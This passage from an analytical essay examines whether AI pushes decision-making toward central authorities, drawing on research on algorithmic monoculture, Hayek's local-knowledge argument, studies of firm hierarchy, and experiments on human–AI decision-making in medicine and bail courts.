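Shared reliance on one system can also make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model two firms that hire in turn from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that even when the algorithm is more accurate than a human evaluator and each firm is right to choose it, the two firms together can hire weaker candidates than they would with separate evaluators. The second firm chooses from the remaining candidates, and an independent ranking would give it new evidence about them.

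For example, in one of their ranking models, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 3, 2 and 1. The accuracies can be set so that a human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. Each firm then does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, their two hires are worth 4.47 in total on average, compared with 4.48 when the firms use two independent human evaluators.

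That is a loss of about a quarter of one percent. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as what firms reach by choosing for themselves. The proof assumes that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. It also assumes that firms choose their advice freely, so it sets no limit on the loss when an authority imposes one system on everybody.

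Most public decisions differ from hiring because one town's choice of parks doesn't limit another's. The larger worry is that every town will make the same mistake. Buying AI systems from different companies may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

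Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the agreement between models is error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found even closer agreement in forecasting. Older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because any two forecasters' errors on a question depend partly on the same outcome. Two people who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated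 errors. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on what one counts as independence and on which models and questions one includes. Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, but the test was too weak to rule this out.

How much shared error matters depends on how harm adds up. If 1,000 communities each get a decision wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another, they make 50 errors on average, usually between 36 and 64, and practically never more than 100. A single system that gets the decision wrong everywhere at once 3% of the time averages only 30 errors, but it makes none 97% of the time and 1,000 the other 3%. If each error does the same harm wherever and whenever it happens, the shared system is better.

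Now suppose communities can rescue one another, with enough help for 100 at a time. Among the separate communities, almost every one that fails gets help. When the shared system fails, 900 communities get none, which averages 27 unaided failures per decision. This makes the shared system much worse, especially if the failure is permanent. Tailoring the plans to each community doesn't protect against this, because a thousand different plans can all contain the same mistake.

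Real communities fall somewhere between these two cases. They copy each other and hire the same consultants, so their errors are not independent either. A shared system can also be corrected everywhere at once, but only if someone notices the error, which is harder when no neighboring town is doing anything different.

### Self-rule for its own sake

When there are no spillovers, the tailoring center gives each district exactly the parks and taxes it would have chosen. Anyone who still prefers local choice must value something the welfare totals leave out. Follesdal reports that critics complain that subsidiarity values local institutions only as a means to an end. Aristotle held something like the critics' view, because he thought belonging to a city-state was part of a full human life as well as a way to secure other goods.

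Catholic social teaching has its own version of this principle. Pope Pius XI wrote in 1931 that it is an injustice for a larger body to take over what smaller ones can do. By that standard, a central body that took over the running of a town's parks would wrong the town even if it ran them perfectly. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the letter that founded modern Catholic social teaching.

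An instrumentalist, who judges institutions by their results, can answer that these values are results too. Follesdal surveys six justifications for subsidiarity, including freedom, efficiency and protection from domination, and all six appeal to the interests of individual people. The instrumentalist can count those interests among the results. Residents may enjoy having a say, become more capable by governing themselves, and be safer if the center's aims later change. A town also rules itself only in a loose sense, because a resident who loses every local vote lives under other people's decisions, much as she would under the center. Follesdal is less convinced by versions of subsidiarity that shield local governments from interference than by versions that promote people's interests, partly because the first kind doesn't limit how a local government treats its own residents.

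This reply seems weakest on the interest in having a say. A center can't satisfy that interest by providing better parks, so adding it to the total comes close to accepting that self-rule matters in itself. But the instrumentalist can still insist on weighing self-rule against income. In the two-district example, self-rule would have to be worth about 1% of everyone's income to justify local choice at *κ* = 0.2, and about 4% at *κ* = 0.4. These thresholds assume a center that knows what people want and tries to provide it, and they are lower if it does either badly.

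## Does AI remove the advantage of local knowledge?

Even a central authority that knew exactly what each town wanted would still need to know local conditions, such as which bridge is failing and which contractor does poor work. The information test has therefore usually favored people near the problem. The best-known argument for leaving decisions to them is about markets and came out of a dispute over whether a socialist state could plan an economy.

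### Hayek's argument

The economist Ludwig von Mises started the socialist calculation debate in 1920. He argued that if the state owned all the factories and machines, nobody would trade them, so they would have no real prices and planners could not tell which uses were worth the cost. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself.

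In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) replied that no board could ever have enough information. He accepted that a body of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. Some of this is what economists now call tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot easily write down or pass on.

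Hayek saw two obstacles to sending such knowledge to a center. Statistics have to lump together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may matter a great deal for a particular decision. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because circumstances change, so a board that collected all the reports before issuing orders would act too late. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

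That person's decisions still have to fit with everyone else's, and Hayek's solution was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without having to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. His case for local decisions therefore depends partly on prices to coordinate them.

### A model of headquarters and local managers

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI could overcome both obstacles by turning local knowledge into data that anyone can copy and by letting one decision maker process far more data at once. They are referring to transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do all the cognitive work people can.

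Their basic model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each can put effort into making the business more valuable, for instance when a manager learns what her neighborhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort, because nobody can list in advance everything that might be worth learning. A manager therefore makes the effort only if she expects a share of what it produces, and her share depends on who owns the café.

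The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join the business. Two numbers matter for a manager. Local autonomy, *α*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the value of her extra effort she could get on her own, compared with working alongside headquarters. The coordination multiplier, *λ*, is 1 or more and measures how much more her effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. If her effort is worth 1 when she and headquarters have only her café, there are three cases:

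- Half the time, she joins before headquarters and works alone. Her effort adds *α* if she owns her café and nothing if headquarters owns it.
- One-sixth of the time, she joins headquarters before the other manager does. Her effort adds 1 if she owns her café, or *λ* if headquarters owns both.
- One-third of the time, she joins last. Everyone is then present, so ownership makes no difference.

Leaving out the last case, her reward for extra effort is 1/6 + *α*/2 if she owns the café and *λ*/6 if headquarters does. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

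*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Headquarters also has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold central ownership always produces a larger total. Below the threshold, central ownership can still produce a larger total if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

The result changes if each manager's knowledge is stuck in her head. Headquarters may own the second café, but it can't do anything useful with it until the second manager joins. The coordination gain disappears from the one-sixth case, and headquarters gets no extra incentive from ownership. Local ownership is then better whenever *α* is above zero, which is Hayek's conclusion. With *α* at 0.2 and *λ* at 2, a manager's rewards for extra effort are:

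| Owner of the cafés | Knowledge stays with the managers | Headquarters can obtain the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Local managers | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Headquarters | 0.17 | 0.33 |

So AI that could extract the managers' knowledge would reverse the result in this example, but not in every case. With *α* at 0.4, the threshold rises to 2.2, so the managers would still work harder as owners, and the model does not determine which arrangement is better overall.

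### How much can headquarters process?

Even knowledge that travels easily is no use to a headquarters too busy to take it in. Suppose a chain has *N* cafés and headquarters can process only *K* of them in the time it has to decide. If coordination gains arise only for those *K*, the sufficient condition for central ownership becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and *α* at 0.2, the second part of the formula is 1 + 0.2 × 101/99, or 1.204. The first part depends on how many cafés headquarters can process.

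| Cafés headquarters can process (*K*) | Threshold for *λ* |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.04 |
| 50 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 1.20 |

At a threshold of 12, central direction would have to make a manager's effort 12 times as productive, which is hard to imagine in a café. At 1.2, a gain of about 20% would be enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K*, because models can now read hundreds of pages or more at once, look up facts in much larger collections and work faster.

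Much of this drop arises because headquarters in the model must own all 100 cafés or none, and a manager has much less reason to make an effort if headquarters owns the café but can't process its information. By the same arithmetic, a headquarters that took over only the ten cafés it could handle would need a *λ* of just 1.2 for those ten. Limited processing therefore restricts how many units a center can usefully run, but doesn't rule out central control of some of them. As AI improved, a center might gradually take over more units.

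Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate *λ* or *α* for any real business. They also assume that *λ* is the same whether headquarters coordinates two units or a hundred, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

An increase in total surplus can still leave the local side worse off. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives an example in which a wholesaler and a retailer each know something essential and split the revenue equally. Because each keeps only half of what its effort brings in, both do too little, and the total surplus after the cost of effort is 3/16. If the wholesaler uses sensors and software to learn everything the retailer knows about local demand, it can pay her just enough to cover her effort. The total surplus rises to 1/4, but the retailer's share falls from 3/32 to zero. A retailer who expected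 this would have good reason to keep what she knows out of the wholesaler's database.

### Evidence from older technology

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's most direct evidence comes from two retail chains. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system, software that follows rules written by people, to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to promote and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 a system was writing each store's replenishment orders automatically. Central managers chose what each store would stock.

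Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that US retail has become more concentrated. The four largest firms' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. In the wider economy, firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns technology older than modern AI. The main exception is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model made the key decisions for a small shop and made no profit, though newer models have since surpassed the one it used. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

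The two company histories are good evidence that companies can use computers to take decisions away from local managers. The figures on concentration are much weaker evidence, because they show sales moving to large firms, and a large firm can still let its store managers decide a lot. The decline of small shops also began too early for computers to explain all of it. Brynjolfsson and Benzell cite research in which mom-and-pop firms' share of US retail sales fell from 70% in 1948 to 39% in 1997. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the share of single-store businesses at roughly half in 1977. If these figures measure about the same thing, most of the fall came before Mrs. Fields or Walmart had its system.

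### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why some decisions might stay local even with very capable AI. One is that a system trained on past data may handle common situations well but fail in rare ones, while people often learn from very few examples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this human advantage to shrink as AI improves.

Delay is a more lasting obstacle because no signal travels faster than light. A rover on Mars has to act by itself when instructions from Earth take minutes to arrive, and trading software can gain from being near the exchange. But few government decisions depend on milliseconds, and where delay does require a nearby decision-maker, it could be another AI system.

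The law can also prevent centralization. Competition rules can block mergers, privacy rules can stop firms from pooling data, and licensing rules may require a doctor or pilot to stay in charge. People may also want a human to make some decisions, such as sentencing a criminal. A distant judge could satisfy that preference, so it is a clearer reason to keep decisions human than to keep them local. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect all these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy if AI and communications keep improving, though local decisions may do better during periods of turbulence.

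In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their paper, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well decentralize decisions. In a franchise, many local decisions already follow a manual, while much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. If AI makes that knowledge easy to copy, a franchisee may no longer need the franchise. A restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock with tools that only large companies could once afford. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it.

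Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can decentralize decisions when headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, but they expect central control to prevail where coordination matters a lot. In the model, Goldfarb's franchisee has a higher *α* because she can do more alone. If *α* rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold with two managers rises from 1.6 to 2.5. Whether AI centralizes decisions then depends on how much it helps headquarters coordinate compared with how much it helps managers work without headquarters, and neither side has measured this.

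Coordination is important, but Goldfarb argues that independent businesses can share it. Shopify and Amazon's marketplace provide millions of small sellers with payments, logistics and data, while the sellers choose what to sell. But a platform that ranks products and sets fees has considerable real authority over its sellers, so this arrangement is only partly decentralized.

His argument also depends on many people having access to good AI. By late 2024, 40% of US adults under 65 used generative AI, which suggests faster adoption than for computers or the internet. But senior leaders use it more than other employees. Makridis, in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analyzed Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees and found that by early 2026 a little over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently, compared with a little over 20% of employees who managed nobody. Workers don't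 always get access through their firm, though. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not adopted it, and sometimes don't use it when their firm has.

### Do firms that adopt AI move decisions up or down?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig left it to future research to test whether firms that adopt AI centralize their decisions. The studies that come closest agree that AI goes with flatter firms, meaning firms with fewer layers of management:

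- Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, used the online resumes of 18.1 million employees to map the layers in 3,454 US public companies. The average company had six, and companies became flatter after adopting AI.
- Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, found that as firms invested in AI, their share of junior workers rose and their shares of middle managers and senior staff fell.
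- Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared US startups built around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. The AI startups were 25% smaller, had a share of managers about 15% lower and were flatter by half a seniority level.

The evidence for a causal effect is modest. In an October 2025 draft, Ewens and Giroud measured AI adoption by the number of AI-related jobs a company advertised, and its link with fewer layers of hierarchy was significant only at the 10% level. Their data end in 2023, before most of today's AI tools existed. The startups Kim and Koning studied chose to build around AI, and their founders may have wanted small, flat companies anyway.

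A more basic problem is that fewer layers could mean either more central control or less, and the resumes would look the same either way. Suppose a chain lays off the regional managers who used to approve discounts. The decision has moved up if headquarters now uses software to set every store's discounts, but down if store managers now use it to set their own.

The theories behind these studies allow for both outcomes. In one group of models, managers exist to solve problems that workers can't, so AI that makes workers more knowledgeable lets them make more decisions. In another, top executives delegate because they can't process all the information themselves, so AI that helps them process it lets them make more decisions themselves. Both groups of models predict firms with fewer layers of management. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which models how AI agents take over work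 in organizations, leaves open whether decisions become more or less centralized. The effect on authority depends on who can judge the AI's output, spot exceptions and take responsibility.

Whether AI centralizes decisions may depend as much on the kind of tool as on its power. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* compares how much a technology helps managers supervise with how much it reduces their subordinates' need for supervision. It predicts that software for coordinating with colleagues will reduce the number of managers and decentralize decisions. By the same reasoning, software that monitors workers should centralize them. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) proposes that centralization can reinforce itself as AI systems improve and data accumulate, reducing autonomy in most jobs except those that manage the AI. The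 paper offers this as a hypothesis and has no data to test it.

OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* uses a survey of managers to measure how widely employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States use software that automates or supports managers' tasks. Managers who used such tools reported more autonomy to make decisions, more information and greater speed. This is some evidence against the idea that software always takes decisions away from middle managers. But the survey records managers' own impressions, and a manager could as easily gain autonomy from the workers below her as from the executives above.

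On current evidence, AI seems to reduce the number of managers, but we don't know whether the decisions they made mostly move up or down the hierarchy. Better evidence would come from tracking who makes particular decisions, such as setting prices or approving hires, before and after a firm adopts AI.

### From firms to governments

The point about information applies fairly well to governments. If cameras and vehicle sensors report every pothole, a national roads agency may know as much about a town's roads as the town's engineer does. Da Silva found the appeal to local knowledge most convincing for single decisions, and live data could give a central government that kind of knowledge. AI would also let a national ministry review every town's plans, when before it had time to review only a few.

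Goldfarb's reply also applies to governments. A small town that can't afford a hydrologist could use AI to study its own flood risk and depend less on the state. In firms and governments, local people may also learn less about local conditions if they expect the center to overrule them. A center that relied on its engineers' past knowledge would then have less and less new knowledge to copy.

Some other parts of the argument apply poorly to government. Walmart can learn what customers want from what they pay for, but a government can't learn this way how much people value a free public park. Hayek wrote that only individuals know the relative importance of their own aims, and language models' mixed record at predicting survey answers suggests that this is still an obstacle. A ministry can use sensors to find a pothole, but not to learn whether the town would rather fix it or keep the library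 open on Saturdays.

Walmart is also a weaker counterexample to Hayek than it looks, because it plans centrally within a market whose prices reflect what trucks, land and labor are worth elsewhere. Hayek made a similar point about large factories, which keep running because they can draw on the surrounding economy for unexpected needs. A government that planned a whole economy would have no outside prices to rely on.

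However, Hayek's case for local decisions is weaker for towns than for businesses. He relied on prices to coordinate separate decisions, as when businesses use less tin because scarcity has made it more expensive. But a town that pollutes a river usually pays nothing for the harm downstream. Towns therefore lack a price signal unless they create a substitute, such as a pollution charge or a bargain with their neighbors. AI might make such bargains easier to reach. When a town's decisions greatly affect other places, local knowledge alone doesn't justify local control.

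Firms and governments also differ in whether they need consent. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, headquarters and the managers jointly choose who will own the cafés and can share the gains. A national government can often take over a policy area from a town without its agreement and without paying it. Goldfarb has "quibbles" with the leap from a model of firms to conclusions about Hayek and socialism, but leaves it to others to judge.

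Losing bargaining power, as the retailer did, may matter even more in politics than in business. Brynjolfsson and Benzell point out that leaders of companies and states have always had to delegate because they needed what other people knew, which limited how much power anyone could concentrate. A provincial governor who understands the local water supply can refuse a bad order, and the central government has to take the refusal seriously. If the central government can get equally good knowledge of the water supply from an AI system, the governor loses that leverage, even if the province's formal powers stay the same.

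## At a given level, should a person, an AI system or both decide?

Local officials may stop learning about local conditions if an AI system will make the decision anyway, even when their own town hall runs the system. It therefore helps to hold the level fixed and ask only whether a person, an AI system or both should decide.

### Why a less aligned person might get the final say

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal, such as the head of an agency, who gives a decision either to a human agent or to an AI system. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants. The human agent has her own preferences, but with some effort she can learn what the options are worth. If the AI has the final say, she has less reason to make that effort. In this model, a principal who wants the agent's effort is more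 likely to give her the final say, will invest less in making the AI reliable, and may even adopt a biased AI.

Aghion and Tirole argue that people learn more when nobody can overrule them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) notes that, paradoxically, a superior in their model may get a better-informed subordinate by staying uninformed herself, since she then can't credibly interfere. If an AI adviser kept her well informed, she could no longer encourage her subordinate to learn in this way.

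A small example with the same features shows how the results arise. The head of a city's roads department needs a repair plan, and the best plan is worth 1 to him. An AI system finds that plan with probability *r* and otherwise has no answer. An engineer learns about the options with probability *e*, and the effort reduces her payoff by *e*²/2. If she learns about them, she picks her favorite plan, which is worth 1 to her and 0.8 to the head. The head's favorite is worth only 0.5 to her. If nobody finds a plan, everyone gets nothing.

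If the engineer has the final say, she uses her own plan when she is informed and the AI's plan otherwise. Her expected payoff is *e* + (1 − *e*) × 0.5*r* − *e*²/2, which is highest when *e* = 1 − 0.5*r*. The head's expected payoff is 0.8*e* + (1 − *e*)*r*.

If the AI has the final say, the engineer's plan matters only when the AI has no answer. Her payoff is 0.5*r* + (1 − *r*)*e* − *e*²/2, so she chooses *e* = 1 − *r*. The head gets *r* + 0.8(1 − *r*)*e*.

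| AI finds the best plan (*r*) | Effort if engineer decides | Value to head | Effort if AI decides | Value to head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.50 | 0.700 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.740 | 0.40 | 0.728 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.800 | 0.20 | 0.832 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.845 | 0.10 | 0.908 |

The engineer should have the final say until *r* reaches two-thirds, even though her goals differ slightly from the head's. An AI that works half the time leaves the head worse off than having no AI, because the engineer studies less. He gains from having an AI only when *r* passes three-quarters.

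Bias in the AI can help for a similar reason. Suppose the AI works half the time but leans toward plans that the engineer dislikes, worth 0.2 to her and 0.9 to the head. If she has the final say, she raises her effort to 0.9 to avoid having to use one of those plans, and the head's payoff rises from 0.725 to 0.765.

The case for a weaker AI depends more on the example's assumptions than the case for letting the engineer decide. If studying the options took her twice as much effort, she would learn less to begin with, and every improvement in the AI would help the head. The AI should still take over at two-thirds. The example also assumes that the engineer has no professional pride and that no boss can pay her to be attentive.

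Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that keeping people attentive by rewarding accuracy gets more expensive as AI errors become rarer. In their simplest case, a person checks an AI's answers and catches an error with probability *e*, again at a cost of *e*²/2. If she earns a reward for every correct final answer, her effort affects her reward only when the AI is wrong. To keep *e* at 0.5, the reward must be 5 if the AI errs 10% of the time, and 50 if it errs 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that even with more complicated rewards for accuracy, the necessary payment grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

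They solve this by planting cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and paying the checker a bonus for each one she catches. If 5% of cases are plants and the bonus is 10, she again chooses *e* = 0.5, but the expected bonus is only 0.25 per case, however accurate the AI is. This works only if she can't tell the plants from the real cases. Planting cases also weakens the argument for giving people authority just to keep them alert, at least where an office knows enough right answers to make convincing plants.

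### People and AI systems, alone and together

Most experiments on people working with AI show whether adding a person improves the result, though they don't measure effort directly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The result depended on which was stronger alone, a split that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls decisive. The combination beat people by 0.46 when they were the stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it was.

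The same team's newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. Its results are similar to those of the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better when people and AI split the task into parts, although those studies may have differed in other ways.

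Only 171 of the newer results include the AI working alone, and they vary a great deal. The standard is also demanding, because an office has to choose between the person and the AI in advance, while the analysis uses whichever did better in the results, which slightly favors the one that got lucky. Still, in two largely separate sets of experiments, adding a person to a stronger AI usually made its decisions worse.

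Some of the best trials are in medicine, and their results support different answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Newer models are stronger than GPT-4, so the gap between a model alone and a doctor using one may well have widened.

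The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening had a much better result. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their scans or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading. It also reduced the reading work by 44%, with no increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings.

Sánchez suggests that the results differ because some advice is easier to check. A radiologist can look at the spot that the software has marked, while a doctor who wants to check a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. Neither trial tested this explanation, but it fits both results and offers a practical way to judge whether AI advice is likely to help.

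### Accepting bad advice and overriding good advice

Human review can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept bad advice from an automated system. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

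Real systems err less often than this one did, and the readers knew that no patient would suffer. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which doctors did about as badly when they were told the same wrong advice came from a human expert, so a human adviser would not necessarily be safer.

An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. Working unaided, ten British screening readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI had failed to mark, but only 39% when they worked with the AI.

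People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgment and was right, people switched only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Forming an opinion first may explain why these people resisted the AI's advice more than Dratsch's radiologists did.

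The evidence from courts is mostly about judges overriding algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a US city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than chance, while the other 10% did better than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that these better judges were much less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, while the weaker ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predict little. The bail study covers only 62 judges, so the successful group is tiny.

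*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw an algorithm's risk score in a random half of the cases. Seeing the score made the judge agree with its recommendations somewhat more often, but did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, and so would following those of Llama 3, an older language model.

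The score used in Wisconsin is a simple formula based on age and criminal record, so the trial provides little evidence about what a current AI system could do. It does show that whether the judge or the algorithm is better depends partly on values. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge is clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone whom the police later rearrest. Below that ratio, it is unclear from the data which is better.

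Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges rely too much on such tools, and cite evidence from sentencing that the tools' influence fell over time. But advice can also change decisions without making anyone better informed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, apparently because it protected judges from blame if something went wrong.

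Keeping the two judgments separate avoids some of these problems. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer and, if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. It was more accurate than giving a person AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but needed a second person in 22–49% of cases.

The advantage of using a second person as a tiebreaker over always following the AI is less clear. The AI disagreed with the first person in about 34 of 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People who received advice got roughly 17 or 18 of the 34 right. Tiebreakers got about 21 right, as would someone who always sided with the AI. On these averages, a tiebreaker takes a second person's time and keeps the decision with a human, but is no more or less accurate than always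 following the AI.

Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI systems outperformed groups of only people or only AI systems. People and AI systems made different mistakes, which partly canceled out. This is some reason to keep human judges even where an AI is better on average, as long as the judges form their own view before seeing the AI's answer.

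### Do people lose the skill of deciding?

All these arrangements assume that people can still judge a case when they need to. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it to detect growths. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison covers only three months before and three months after, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

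A Norwegian trial that followed the same doctors for longer found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% afterward, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI but showed no clear gain or loss after they stopped using it. The evidence for that last result is weaker because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

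For experienced doctors, the Norwegian trial's margin of error excludes a relative fall as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. In both studies, the doctors kept examining every patient themselves, so we can't use the colonoscopy data to estimate how much an official would forget if she handled no cases for five years while software decided them.

### Four ways to divide the work

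Suppose an office decides whether 1,000 benefit claims are valid. An official working alone would get 800 right and an AI system 900, and their errors are independent. Both would be right on 720 claims, only the AI system on 180, and only the official on 80.

If the AI advises and the official responds at the rates that Berger and colleagues measured, she accepts its correct advice on 61 of those 180 claims and keeps her own correct answer on 64 of the 80. In total, she decides 845 claims correctly, more than she would alone but fewer than the AI would alone, which matches the pattern in the pooled experiments. The table compares this arrangement with three others.

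| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Conditions that favor it |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises, official decides | 845 | She has relevant knowledge that the AI lacks, and its advice is easy to check |
| AI decides, official may veto | 895 | Delay is costly, mistakes are reversible, and most vetoes are correct |
| AI decides routine cases and refers the rest | 928 | The AI reliably flags its doubtful cases, and people do better on them |
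| AI decides alone | 900 | The AI is clearly better, and someone can measure its results over many cases |

AI advice makes most sense where people already decide better than the AI, or where they can see things that nobody has recorded, such as how a family is living. It also helps if people find out how their decisions turned out. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that such feedback helps people judge both their own accuracy and the AI's. Bail judges get only some of this feedback, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

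The figure for the veto assumes that the official has time to check 100 randomly chosen claims and treats the AI's decisions on them as she would treat advice. Her vetoes reduce the number of correct decisions by about five, because only about 35% of them are right. If all mistakes are equally bad, a veto helps only when more than half of the vetoes are right. Judging by the evidence from bail courts, most judges would fall short of that. An office could limit vetoes to people with good veto records, though it would need many cases to tell skill from luck.

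Referral does best here because I assumed that the AI refers the claims it is more likely to get wrong. It gets 96% of the 800 routine claims right but only 66% of the other 200, while the official gets 80% of those 200 right. If she got only 60% of them right, the total would fall to 888, and the office would do better to let the AI decide everything, which would get 900 right. *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go* (Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade, 2024) advises that offices can safely delegate routine decisions while complex ones need human judgment. This example qualifies that advice, because a complex case should go to a person only if people are better at deciding it.

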